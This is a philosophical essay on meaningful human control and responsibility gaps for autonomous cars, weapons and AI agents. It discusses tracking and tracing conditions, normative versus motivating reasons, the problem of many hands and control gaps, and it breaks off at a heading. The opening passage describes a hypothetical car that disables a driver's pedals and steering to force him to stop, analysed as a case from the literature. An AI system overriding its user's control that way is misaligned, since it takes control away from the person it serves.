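It can also be unclear whose reasons a car has followed. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine a car that responds to a proximal reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distal one. Lucy is driving by hand in thick fog, and the car swerves around a wreck she hasn't seen. It has put her plan to get home safely above her intention to drive straight on. John reaches the same wreck later. He knows he has a duty to stop and help, but he doesn't feel like it and tries to accelerate away. The car disables the pedals and steering wheel, pulls over and tells him to put on his safety vest. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio explain that the car has put the legal duty of rescue above John's plan to go home. But the duty was John's own, so the car followed his reasons in one sense and overrode them in another.

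Philosophers distinguish two kinds of reason. A **motivating reason** is the consideration an agent acts on, good or bad. A **normative reason** is a consideration that actually counts for or against an act. Someone who takes an umbrella because she wrongly expects rain has a motivating reason but no normative reason. John had a normative reason to stop, but it did not motivate him. The distinction applies at every point on the scale, since a turn of the wheel and a plan for the whole evening can both rest on a mistake.

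Calvert and colleagues use the word "reasons" for any factor that can motivate and explain human behaviour, such as intentions and plans, and Mecacci and colleagues use it in much the same way. In 2022 the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argued that this is the wrong kind of reason for a system to track. He uses a case that theories of reasons-responsiveness set out to explain, that of an addict with an irresistible urge. The addict's motivating reasons are his craving and his belief that the drug will satisfy it. His behaviour may respond well to these reasons. If he learned that his dealer had moved, for example, he would go to the new address. But he cannot respond to the reasons against taking the drug, such as the harm to his health and friendships. If responsiveness to motivating reasons were enough for control, the addict would have control. Tracking owes much of its appeal to the theory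 of guidance control, so it should concern the same kind of reason as that theory does.

This seems right about persons. Fischer and Ravizza ask whether the agent would recognise sufficient reasons to do otherwise, including moral ones, and a craving is not such a reason. The 2018 text on systems supports both readings. In one note, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system must be able to track the moral and legal reasons relevant in the context, which suggests normative reasons. In another, they warn that meaningful human control does not protect against "evil human controllers", which makes more sense if a system can satisfy the condition by following a controller's bad motives.

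### When everyone has the same reason

If tracking concerns normative reasons, it becomes harder to say whose reasons a system tracks. A reason is *agent-relative* if it depends on a particular relation to the person who has it, and *agent-neutral* if it doesn't. If you should visit a woman in hospital because she is your mother, your reason is agent-relative, and a stranger doesn't share it. But if you should visit her because it would make her happy, anyone who could cheer her up as much has the same agent-neutral reason to go. Classical utilitarians hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral, because they think everyone ought to bring about as much happiness as possible.

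Veluwenkamp's argument has three premises:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition does an important part of that work.
3. If all normative reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot do that work.

He concludes that the account, as its proponents have defended it, is incompatible with any moral theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

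In support of the first premise, Veluwenkamp separates the worry that nobody is responsible from the worry that we cannot find out who is. He thinks an account of control has to address both, because the philosopher Robert Sparrow objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that a just war requires us to be able to hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. If "control" meant only that a weapon always minimised casualties, knowing that the weapon was under control wouldn't help a court find the culprit after an unlawful killing. The premise is convincing if it requires only conditions that a court could apply to individuals. It would be too demanding if it required the account to identify the culprit by itself. Even guidance control does not do that, since someone must first pick out a person and an act.

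Veluwenkamp supports the second premise with quotations. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write that identifying the bearers of reasons helps determine which agents are in control and to what extent. Calvert and colleagues write that drivers are "fully responsible for what the vehicle does", depending on how far it responds to their intentions. This line is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from a passage about ordinary operational control, and Calvert and colleagues go on to say that meaningful human control requires more. But their verdict on the stranded truck drivers relies on tracking, and the 2023 paper explicitly infers responsibility from it. The premise is therefore true of this later work, but less clearly true of the 2018 account, which never says that the person whose reasons a system tracks must be responsible.

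To test the third premise, suppose we want to know whether a car tracks the driver's reasons or the manufacturer's. We need a possible case in which the driver's reasons change but the manufacturer's don't, to see whether the car behaves differently. Such cases are easy to find for motivating reasons, because the driver might decide to go to a bar instead of home. But if all normative reasons are agent-neutral, the driver and the manufacturer have the same normative reasons in every possible case, so we can't use this test for them.

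The premise seems correct, and the problem probably extends beyond Veluwenkamp's conclusion. Many opponents of utilitarianism believe that each of us has an agent-relative reason not to kill. The driver then has a reason that *she* not kill the pedestrian, and the engineer has a reason that *he* not kill them. These reasons are different, but both apply when a pedestrian steps into the road, and braking satisfies both. A car that brakes therefore tracks both reasons, and its braking doesn't show who would be to blame if it failed to brake. Giving up utilitarianism would not help much to identify who is responsible in the accidents people worry about most.

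A utilitarian might reply that people with the same ultimate reason should still do different things. The engineer should have tested the sensors last year, and the driver should be watching the road now. This is true and useful for assigning blame, but it separates people by what they could know and do, and we could do that whether or not the car tracked any reasons.

Veluwenkamp considers three ways forward. Defenders of the account could insist that normative reasons are agent-relative, but this would commit them to rejecting utilitarianism and many other forms of consequentialism. They could instead let systems track motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody because they are states of somebody's mind. But then they could no longer draw support from theories like guidance control and would have to justify the account some other way. Veluwenkamp prefers to give up the second premise.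 Tracking would then require only that a system respond to the relevant normative reasons and facts, and the tracing condition alone would determine who is responsible.

The option Veluwenkamp prefers seems the best of the three. It lets engineers build a car that brakes for pedestrians without first deciding whose reason that is, and it doesn't make the pedestrian at the zebra crossing responsible for the van. But it relies heavily on the tracing condition, which several people can satisfy at once and which concerns what they were in a position to understand rather than what they did.

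### The commander who knew

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military commander who knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war, but uses it anyway in an unlawful attack and gains the advantage she wanted. They hold that the weapon satisfies both the tracking and the tracing condition. It fails to respond to some important moral reasons, but it responds to the commander's "(wrong) relevant moral reasons" and to the features of the battlefield that she wants it to respond to. They add that she is clearly culpable, morally and legally.

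If motivating reasons count, these verdicts fit together, because the weapon tracks the commander's reasons and she is to blame for what it does. If normative reasons count, the weapon does not track them, because the considerations that make the attack unlawful make no difference to its behaviour, and so it is outside meaningful human control. But the commander is equally culpable on either reading, because she did wrong through her own reasons-responsive deliberation, knew what she was doing, and had no excuse. So on the normative reading, tracking is not necessary for a person to be blameworthy for what a system does. Similarly, an arsonist is to blame for a fire even though the fire responds to no reasons.

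The case is awkward for the idea that an autonomous system becomes part of the mechanism through which a person acts. If the weapon were part of the commander's mechanism, the whole mechanism would be unresponsive to the reasons against the attack, and she would seem to lack guidance control over the killings. Fischer and Ravizza could still correctly hold her responsible by tracing her responsibility back to the decision to launch, as they do with the drinker who later loses control. But then only her own mind has to be responsive, when she decides, and the weapon's responsiveness is irrelevant to her blame.

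Tracking doesn't seem necessary for blame on the motivating reading either, though one might favour that reading because it sounds odd to deny meaningful control to a commander whose weapon did just what she wanted. Suppose she had wanted to spare a hospital, and the weapon hit it because, as she knew, it could not recognise hospitals. The weapon would have failed to track her motives on that point, but she would still be to blame for taking the risk.

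The stranded truck drivers differ from her in what they knew and could do. Their leader had concealed his plan, and drivers in such convoys may follow only 0.3 seconds behind the truck in front, with almost no view of the road ahead. When tracking fails, people who could not have foreseen or prevented the failure can be excused because of their ignorance or lack of opportunity, which are grounds for excuse whether or not tracking fails.

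### Reasons that come with a role

Baum and colleagues agree with Veluwenkamp that tracking concerns normative reasons, but reply to his worry about agent-neutrality. In their main example, the head of a research group lets an AI agent handle her correspondence. She has a reason to keep certain manuscripts confidential because her institution has a confidentiality policy, and a reason to make time for certain students because she supervises them. Baum and colleagues argue that these considerations are agent-relative "by construction" because they enter the AI agent's instructions through her roles, even if they ultimately rest on reasons that everybody shares. The AI agent tracks *her* reasons, and we can attribute responsibility to her because of the roles she occupies.

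With this reply, the test that agent-neutrality had ruled out can be used again. If a colleague took over her students, she would lose her special reason to make time for them and the colleague would gain one, but the reasons of the company that sells the agent would not change. An agent that tracks her reasons should then handle the students' requests differently. So when one person holds the relevant role, tracking can still identify that person.

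Baum and colleagues acknowledge that this restricts the framework to cases with such a person. Their analysis of responsibility does not cover cases where several people share oversight or an institution takes the place of a person. It therefore excludes the zebra crossing, with its drivers, pedestrians, manufacturers and road authority, and much of the traffic for which Mecacci and Santoni de Sio designed their scale.

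Even in the simple case, the supervisor's role alone may identify who is responsible. A utilitarian would say that the role merely marks who is best placed to serve ends that everyone has reason to serve. We could learn who supervises the students from the department's records, and testing the AI agent would add nothing. If the agent ignored all the students' requests, it would not be tracking the supervisor's reason to make time for them, but they could still ask her for an explanation. Baum and colleagues could accept this, since they are mainly concerned with who is answerable and they base answerability on the role and the precautions it allows. But doing so would bring them close to the option Veluwenkamp prefers, because something other than tracking would then identify the responsible person.

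The reply does not change the verdict on the commander either. The laws of war bind her in her role, so they give her reasons that are hers in exactly the sense Baum and colleagues mean. She is still to blame, even though her weapon does not track those reasons.

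## Whether a compliant system guarantees a responsible person

A system can also meet both conditions and still injure someone without anybody being to blame, which is the reverse of the commander's case. Many people support meaningful human control in the hope of ruling this out. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, a framework for automated cars, repeats Article 36's step from control to responsibility.

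This step draws on a principle that most people accept, that nobody is to blame for what they did not control. The principle means that blame implies control (*B* → *C*). It does not follow that if somebody had control, somebody is to blame (*C* → *B*), just as winning a lottery requires a ticket but most people with tickets win nothing.

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) comes close to making this mistake. It discusses a commander who activates an autonomous weapon that later kills the wrong person. Because the commander could choose whether to activate the weapon, and nothing would have happened otherwise, the paper concludes that control remains and that we can blame someone after all. But a driver also chooses to start her car, and nothing would have happened if she had left it in the garage. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* points out that if a wheel then comes off,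 she is blameless as long as she drives responsibly, has the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault. The commander may well be to blame for taking a bad risk, but then we need to know what was bad about the risk, and we can't learn that from the choice to activate the weapon alone.

### The missing premises

Theories of responsibility for AI usually treat control as one condition among several. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) requires that an agent controlled an action, that the action caused the outcome, and that the agent believed some other action would have avoided responsibility for the outcome. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, lists four conditions: the general capacities of a responsible agent, some causal role, control and knowledge. The causal role can be small, since parents can be responsible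 for the results of their child's mischief. For Porter, meeting the four conditions makes a harm attributable to a person and opens that person to moral appraisal for it, but does not settle whether they are blameworthy.

To infer from a system's compliance that someone is blameworthy, we would have to show that a single person meets all the usual conditions for deserved blame. That person must have done wrong with guidance control and without an excuse, and must have had adequate knowledge or been culpably ignorant. The wrong must also have contributed to the harm.

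Guidance control is usually the easiest of these conditions to establish, since designers and managers mostly act from ordinary deliberation. The tracing condition helps establish knowledge, and so helps rule out ignorance as an excuse. But neither tracking nor tracing shows that anyone did wrong or that a wrong contributed to the harm. Tracking even makes a wrong less likely. When a car responds more reliably to pedestrians, its builders are more likely to have done their jobs properly, and it is harder to find a wrong behind the few collisions that remain.

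### What the tracing condition supplies

In their abstract, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe tracing as meaning that an outcome can always be traced back to at least one human. Their definition is weaker, since it requires only somebody who is at least in a position to understand the system and to understand that they may face moral reactions themselves.

When an impaired driver causes harm, we trace responsibility back to an earlier wrong, such as her drinking or someone secretly drugging her tea. The tracing condition instead requires that we can trace a system back to somebody's understanding, and a system can meet it even when nobody has done anything wrong.

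A person can also be in a position to understand a system without understanding it. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, listed what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. The list includes the weapon's range and accuracy, its ability to comply with the laws of war on that battlefield, whether the staff could deactivate it immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators had been trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can assess all this merely because official procedures require it. A general with all the manuals and a technical staff is arguably in a position to understand the weapon, but may still misjudge it. Whether the general is to blame depends on how much time and help were available, and on what a conscientious general would have found out.

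Later versions of the condition demand more. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, require that somebody *possesses* sufficient knowledge of the system's capabilities and limitations for each of its relevant actions. This person must also be sufficiently aware of their role as a potential target of moral reactions, and able to live up to it. This is probably a better safety requirement, but it fits blame less well. A designer who could easily have discovered a defect and didn't bother is a standard example of negligence, and we would blame her. She counts as a qualified person under the 2018 definition but not under the 2021 one.

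Understanding a system well does not mean foreseeing every harm it might cause. In one of Porter's examples, a care home robot helps residents stand up and adapts its speed and pressure to their preferences. One resident, Tom, expresses himself in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the combination causes the robot to wrench his shoulders and wrists. Its engineers could know that an adaptive robot might do something unexpected without being able to foresee this injury.

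The person who satisfies the tracing condition may also be the wrong person to blame. Suppose a tester understands a car's defects and knows that people may hold her to account for them. She reports a serious defect to her manager, who releases the car without reading the report. The car satisfies the tracing condition because of the tester, but the manager is to blame. Baum and colleagues require somebody who is "appropriately positioned for moral responsibility", which might rule out a junior tester. But someone in an appropriate position may still have done nothing wrong.

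Finally, people can accept responsibility without being at fault. A company could appoint a director who publicly takes responsibility for whatever its cars do. She would understand as well as anyone could that she was open to moral reactions from others, and she might owe people an explanation after a crash. But she would not have done anything wrong just by taking the job. If she had, a company could ensure that someone was at fault for every future accident just by hiring a director.

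The definition does refer to *legitimate* moral reactions, which excludes scapegoating. But people's actual reactions are a poor guide to which reactions are legitimate. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports an experiment in which people read about a crash and primarily blamed the driver of a partly automated car, even though they acknowledged that the driver had become less aware of the situation and less able to intervene.

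### One collision in four versions

Another of Porter's examples is a good test. Jacinta is on her way to the supermarket in a self-driving car, which takes a detour past a park to avoid a traffic jam. Trees cast striped shadows across the road. A child runs out from behind parked cars, and the sensors detect the child late because of the shadows. The car signals Jacinta to take over, but she has too little time, and the car hits and injures the child.

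In the following four versions, tracking means responding reliably enough to the relevant normative reasons and facts.

- **Careful designers.** The designers tested the car thoroughly, including in shade. A very rare pattern of light delayed the sensors, and nobody could reasonably have foreseen it.
- **A negligent designer.** The engineer in charge of the cameras saw test results suggesting that the car often detected pedestrians late in broken shade. She ran no further tests because the launch was close.
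- **Split knowledge.** The programmers know about the problem with shade but think it is up to users to decide where to use the car. Users accept that they are responsible for the car but, because of poor training, think it can cope with any street.
- **Many small faults.** A supplier, a programmer, a map maker, a mechanic and the person who cleans the sensors each make a small mistake that delays the brakes by 0.1 seconds. The car would have stopped in time if the total delay had been 0.3 seconds or less. It is 0.5 seconds, which is rarely long enough to matter. The company's safety director understands the car well and had no reason to suspect any of the mistakes.

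| Version | Tracking | Tracing | Who is responsible or blameworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful designers | Holds | Holds | The designers are responsible for releasing the car, but nobody is blameworthy |
| A negligent designer | Fails | Holds | The camera engineer is blameworthy |
| Split knowledge | Fails | Fails | Possibly the programmers or whoever neglected the training, possibly nobody |
| Many small faults | Holds | Holds | Each person is responsible for their own mistake, but perhaps nobody is blameworthy for the injury |

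Tracking holds for the careful designers despite the collision, because the 2018 account requires only a reasonable threshold of reliability. The designers exercised guidance control over releasing the car, so in Fischer and Ravizza's sense they are responsible for its release. But they did nothing wrong, and their ignorance was not their fault.

By Porter's stricter standard, people who put an autonomous system to work can be blameworthy even without negligence if its purpose doesn't morally justify the risk to others. This seems right, and it means that the verdict on the careful designers depends on the car being worth the risk, perhaps because cars like it prevent many other injuries. If the car's only purpose were to entertain its passengers, releasing it might well be wrong, and the release would then be the wrong that justifies blame. Porter's standard makes it easier to show that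 somebody did wrong, but we still have to show this before we can blame anyone.

The negligent engineer is the clearest case of deserved blame, even though her car fails the tracking condition. Compliance is therefore not necessary for someone to deserve blame, and it is not sufficient either, because there may be nobody to blame for a car that meets the requirement.

The split-knowledge version, which adapts the 2018 case of the programmers and commanders that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call "arguably a responsibility gap", is the hardest to judge. Here tracking fails as well as tracing, because users who knew about the shade could have compensated for it by driving themselves, much as a crew can compensate for a fuel gauge they know is biased.

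But it isn't clear that nobody is to blame. The programmers knew that the car was dangerous on shaded streets. If they could see that users didn't know this, they should have warned them, and not *feeling* responsible is no excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give a similar example, in which managers and designers have the technical capacity to avoid accidents but not the moral motivation, while drivers have the motivation but not the skills. They conclude that nobody in this case is legitimately open to blame. That seems wrong about the managers and designers, since not caring enough about other people's safety is one of the main things we blame people for.

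The programmers would have a better defence if the company had assured them that it trained users properly. We would then ask who was in charge of the training. If the trainers had also relied on reasonable assurances, there might be nobody to blame. So when a system fails the tracing condition, we have reason to suspect a responsibility gap, but there may not be one.

### The problem of many hands

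When several people each commit a small fault, no single fault seems big enough to make anyone responsible for the harm. If any one of the five people had been more careful, the delay would have been 0.4 seconds and the car would still have hit the child. Each of them can truthfully say that their own mistake made no difference.

Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart define the problem of many hands as a situation in which we can reasonably hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any of its members responsible (quoted in *Moral responsibility and the problem of many hands*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). Bureaucracies and companies had this problem long before self-driving cars. Automation adds more people and organizations. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci list those who may be involved in a single journey: the driver, the manufacturer,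 separate suppliers of the digital systems and the machine learning, other drivers whose data trained the software, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers.

Porter distinguishes three versions of the problem. In the first, we can't find out who contributed what, so responsibility is obscure but not absent. In the second, the contributions are too weak or too entangled to separate. Porter replies that moral responsibility isn't proportional to causal contribution, because it also depends on factors such as what a person could have changed. In the third and most serious version, no individual had enough control or knowledge, although the group as a whole did. Porter argues that a company cannot literally understand anything, so it "knows" only what its members know. He adds that individuals who pursue a project together can each bear a share of responsibility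 for their part.

This is convincing, but each person might be responsible only for a small mistake, which would leave nobody to blame for the child's injury. *Being implicated* describes a large group of people who dump boat paint solvent in a lake because a normally reliable source has told them that it is not toxic. They dump enough to kill the fish many times over. Adam knows that the solvent is toxic and pours in a small amount, which would have been harmless on its own. It is fitting to be indignant with Adam about his recklessness, but not about the death of the fish. That would change if everyone had been culpable, since the fish would then have died because each person fell short.

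If this is right, the five people who delayed the brakes may all be blameworthy for the injury when all five mistakes were careless. If only one mistake was careless and the other four were innocent slips, the person who made the careless one is to blame for carelessness but not for the injury. Who is to blame, and for what, does not depend on whether the car satisfies the tracing condition. The car satisfies it because of the safety director, who made none of the mistakes.

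*Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) suggests that collective responsibility could help close the responsibility gap for weapons. This is more plausible for a company with a common plan than for five people who have never met. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* argues that in a random collection of people, each person is responsible for their own failure and there is no further entity to bear any responsibility. Even if a company is responsible as a group, it doesn't follow that any individual person is responsible.

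### Four responsibility gaps

So far, the question has mostly been whether somebody is to blame, which was also Andreas Matthias's question when he introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that responsibility requires knowledge and control, and that people cannot sufficiently predict or control machines that keep learning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that there are at least four kinds of gap, and that machines that don't learn can also cause them.

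A *culpability gap* exists when a harm involves wrongdoing but nobody can legitimately be blamed for it. One example is an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented. In a *moral accountability gap*, people can't explain their own conduct to others, as when a doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with AI. In a *public accountability gap*, public bodies can't explain their conduct to citizens. An *active responsibility gap* is forward-looking and exists when the people who design or use a system are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

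The requirement is best suited to closing active responsibility gaps. In the 2021 version, tracing directly requires someone with the knowledge, awareness and capacity to do their part, and training can provide much of this. But the definition requires only one such person for each action of the system. A car company with one conscientious safety director and a hundred indifferent engineers could satisfy this condition and still have a large active responsibility gap.

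A compliant system can partly close moral accountability gaps, since somebody who understands its limits can at least explain why they used it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that this doesn't require the system's own reasoning to be explainable, because a manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable car on the road can be accountable for that decision. But a patient wants to know why she received her diagnosis, and a doctor who knows only that the diagnostic software is usually right can't tell her. If the person who understands the software is an engineer the patient will never meet, the gap between patient and doctor remains.

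The requirement helps less with public accountability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that officials, not only IT experts and private companies, must remain able and motivated to understand the systems they use. This would help, but their definition of public accountability also involves a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Some US states have used private contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and the contractors were sometimes unable or unwilling to disclose why it had failed. An engineer at such a company might understand the software perfectly and know that citizens have a right to be angry. The system could then satisfy the 2018 tracing condition even if the engineer told them nothing.

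Santoni de Sio and Mecacci claim that the requirement helps with culpability in two ways. The first is that tracking identifies everyone whose reasons shape what a system does, and so extends blame to people whom a narrow idea of control would miss. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian after its sensing system failed, and the legal process treated the operator on board as the negligent party. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Uber and the Arizona authorities also bear some "prima facie moral culpability", Uber for testing unsafe features on public roads and the authorities for allowing the tests in order to attract technology companies. Tracking is a good way to find people to investigate. But it isn't wrong to want technology companies in one's state. If the authorities are culpable, it may be because they took too little care over safety, which we would have to establish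 separately.

The second benefit is fairness. If drivers have the training they need, a company can't scapegoat them as easily, and people who understood a danger can't plead ignorance of it. The requirement can therefore close culpability gaps that arise because wrongdoers didn't know enough. It leaves open the gaps where nobody could have known enough, and many of those due to small faults. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept part of this, granting that "some culpability gaps are unavoidable and morally acceptable". In the subtitle of *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, Khomkhunsorn (2025) states a different conclusion, that there is no culpability gap but there are gaps in accountability and active responsibility.

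### Is it enough that the conditions are necessary?

Defenders of the account can reply that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present tracking and tracing as *necessary* conditions, as does *Meaningful human control* (2021). They never said that meeting both guarantees that somebody is to blame, so a compliant car with no culprit is not a counterexample.

This is correct, and it answers anyone who reads the two conditions as a complete theory of responsibility. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also set out to describe the control that humans need if responsibility is not to "evaporate" and there is to be "a place to turn to" when things go wrong. An engineer who has met every necessary condition still cannot guarantee that. The conditions are also necessary for *control*, not for someone to be responsible. The negligent engineer is to blame even though tracking fails, and when knowledge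 is split, the programmers may be to blame even though tracing fails.

Further conditions could make the list guarantee a blameworthy person only if they ensured that somebody had done wrong whenever the system caused harm. Nobody should want to design for that, because a collision that is nobody's fault is better than the same collision with somebody at fault.

Porter offers a guarantee of something weaker. She argues that when people delegate a task to an autonomous system, the consequences are as attributable to them as if they had acted personally, even if they could not foresee or control what the system did. This is because they initiated the task and authorised the system to take their place. The argument applies to users like Jacinta, to the developers who set the system's limits and to the regulators who approved it. All are open to moral appraisal for the injury, though not necessarily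 to blame.

If Porter is right, there is a responsible person behind practically every harm that an autonomous system causes. But this guarantee comes from delegation, so it holds equally for systems that fail both conditions. Porter's view is also rather harsh on Jacinta. If she had been driving and hit a child she could not have seen, the injury would be attributable to her only in a thin sense, and relying on an approved car doesn't seem to make it attributable to her in any fuller sense.

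A design requirement could guarantee something more modest, that anyone whose failure leads to a harm will have been able to know better and do better. The tracing condition is too weak for this because it is satisfied if *at least one* person has the right understanding. *Everyone* whose failure could cause serious harm would need the understanding, ability and opportunity that their own role demands. The programmers would have to know what users believe about the car, and the users would have to know about the shade. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci seem to want something like this when they write about the capacities of doctors, officials, managers and drivers, but their definition still requires only one qualified person for each action. Even if the stronger requirement were met, nobody would be to blame for the collision that the careful designers could not have foreseen.

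## Replacing responsibility gaps with control gaps

If no sensible design can guarantee that somebody will be to blame, designers need a different aim. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) propose avoiding control gaps, which arise when machines expose people to a morally unacceptable risk. They think this is the real fault, and that there are no responsibility gaps. When a machine injures someone, they argue, either nobody deserves blame or the people who designed, built or regulated it do.

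Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, develop the idea and apply it to companies and states as well as machines. They define the two gaps roughly as follows:

- **Responsibility gap.** An artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but we cannot blame any human being for it.
- **Control gap.** An agent has less causal control than the moral control it should have or emulate.

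Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp called it guidance control in 2023, after Fischer and Ravizza, but later changed the name to avoid committing to one theory. On their view, most machines lack moral control. A self-driving car is a "minimal agent", which acts on its own and has something like beliefs and goals but cannot respond to moral reasons. At best it can emulate moral control by behaving as if it responded to such reasons.

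Fischer and Ravizza's threshold for persons is too low for machines, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks base the standard on risk instead.

### The incoherence argument

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself:

1. An artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting.
2. We cannot blame any human being for it.
3. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it.
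4. If there is a reason to attribute blame, it is possible to attribute it.
5. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to attribute it.
6. So (1) and (2) cannot both be true.

The first two lines restate the definition, and (5) follows from (3) and (4). But (6) doesn't quite follow, because (2) rules out only human beings. If a company is a moral agent in its own right, we might be able to blame the company but none of its members. For a car, we can easily fix the argument by adding that nobody can sensibly blame the car either.

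Premise (3) is true by stipulation, because Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use "fitting" in a way that implies a reason. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, cite a similar view, that an emotion is fitting if there is a distinctive kind of reason to feel it, though other reasons may outweigh it. But a reason to feel resentment is not obviously a reason to attribute blame to a particular person. Someone who believes in responsibility gaps might say that a terrible event makes resentment fitting even if there is nobody to resent.

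Premise (4) applies the general principle that nobody has a reason to do the impossible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks cite the philosopher Bart Streumer for this principle. It is plausible, since nobody today has a reason to warn the captain of the Titanic, however much good a warning would have done. A harder case is a man who has gambled away money he owes. He can't repay it, but he still seems to have a reason to. A defender of the principle could answer that the man has reasons to do other things, such as apologise and start saving, and that we blame him for the gambling.

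The ambiguity of the word "can" is a bigger problem for the argument than the principle is. We can always blame somebody for a crash in the sense that nothing stops us from blaming an innocent engineer. But when people say that nobody can be blamed, they mean that nobody *deserves* blame. To connect the two senses, we have to read "attributing blame" as attributing it to someone who deserves it. Premise (3) then implies that whenever blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it to someone who deserves it. Believers in responsibility gaps deny this, so the argument gives them little reason to change their minds.

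We can reach the same conclusion without a principle about reasons. According to Clarke, resentment fits only someone who really is blameworthy. If he is right, no resentment is fitting when nobody is blameworthy, and this seems enough to refute the definition above.

The case for control gaps doesn't refute other definitions of a responsibility gap. *Responsibility Gaps*, an overview of the debate, defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories let us attribute and how much our robust intuitions call for. Our intuitions could easily call for more than the theories allow without any contradiction, though we still need to know whether those intuitions are right. John Danaher's "retribution gap", which Oimann and Tollon discuss, is coherent for a similar reason: people want to punish somebody, but there is no suitable target. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks acknowledge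 other useful definitions and say they are concerned only with real shortfalls in responsibility.

### Why there can seem to be a gap

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the intuitions are often wrong, for two reasons. The first, the *no-blame point*, is that an act can be bad, or even wrong, without anyone being blameworthy for it, because the agent may have a justification, an excuse or an exemption. The second, the *indirect-blame point*, is that if the person who acted has an excuse, somebody may still be to blame for an earlier act that led to the harm. This is often the same person, as with a drunk driver, but it can be someone else, as when someone sabotages a car and its driver has an accident.

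In their example, the safety officers and managers of a large industrial plant overlook crucial safety measures, and a machine fails and injures a worker. The employees who run the plant day to day have an excuse, because putting those measures in place was not their job. The safety officers and managers are "enablers", people who make an agent's actions possible without operating it, and they are indirectly to blame. A fully autonomous car has enablers but no operators, so if anyone is to blame for what it does, they are to blame indirectly, like the negligent camera engineer.

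The philosopher Philip Pettit worries that responsibility gaps could let people escape blame by handing their dirty work to an artificial agent. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that anyone who arranges this deliberately is to blame for arranging it. That seems right, and it also applies to a company that deliberately avoids finding out what its product does, since choosing not to know does not excuse the company.

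Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also criticise a common argument for responsibility gaps, which relies on imagining a human in the machine's place. Sparrow, for example, points out that a human who did what an autonomous weapon might do would immediately be charged with war crimes. They reply that a minimal agent is more like a young child, and when a young child hurts someone, we don't think there is blame left over that somebody has to bear. This is a good reply, although we do usually ask what the parents were doing, and we can likewise ask what a machine's enablers were doing.

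### Safer than a human driver, but not safe enough

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks compare two drivers to work out how much control is enough. The drunk driver can't respond properly to the reasons for stopping, so he exposes other people to an unacceptable risk. The sober driver is neither negligent nor reckless, but has an accident when the sun shines in her eyes. She is not to blame, and they conclude that the risk she posed was acceptable, however tragic the accident. In general, an agent has a control gap if and only if it poses a risk that is morally unacceptable for an agent of its kind.

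The words "of its kind" are important because the standard may be stricter for machines than for people. We might forgive people for flaws that are part of being human, such as a driver's limited field of vision, but not forgive a machine for similar flaws that its makers could have removed, for example by fitting a second sensor.

Suppose careful human drivers seriously injure 8 people per 100 million kilometres, and a new automated car injures 4. A second sensor would cut this to 2 at a modest cost, so let 2 be the highest acceptable rate for such cars. The figures below assume that the whole fleet drives 10 billion kilometres a year.

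| | Per 100 million km | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Careful human drivers | 8 | 800 |
| The automated car | 4 | 400 |
| Highest acceptable rate for the car | 2 | 200 |

The fleet injures 400 fewer people a year than human drivers would, but 200 more than is acceptable. It therefore has a control gap, even though it is twice as safe as human drivers.

The manufacturer should fit the sensor soon, because the risk is unacceptable compared with what the manufacturer could easily achieve. This doesn't mean the cars should come off the road, because people would then go back to driving themselves, and there would be 400 more injuries a year.

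This example answers a criticism that Veluwenkamp and Hindriks attribute to Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2024), that the account would make a machine admissible as soon as it made fewer mistakes than people do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that they are not committed to this, because machines may have to meet a higher standard. The reply is correct, but it leaves them without a method for setting that standard. In the example, the number came from the price of a sensor. An average can also hide a serious problem. If most of the people injured were wheelchair users whom the software failed to recognise, the car would not be acceptable even at a rate of 2.

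A stricter standard does not answer another version of the criticism, which is that someone can be to blame for a particular harm even when the overall accident rate is low. A surgeon with the best record in the hospital is still to blame if she harms a patient by operating while drunk. Suppose a fleet injures only 1 person per 100 million kilometres, but one of those injuries happens because an engineer carelessly skipped a test. The engineer is to blame even though the fleet is well within the acceptable rate. This is a problem for Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, since they say that if enablers are to blame, the artificial agent has a control gap. They could reply that the standard applies to each type of situation, so the car has a control gap in the situation the engineer failed to test. That is reasonable, but then no single figure for the whole fleet can show that a car has no control gap.

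### The duty of moral control

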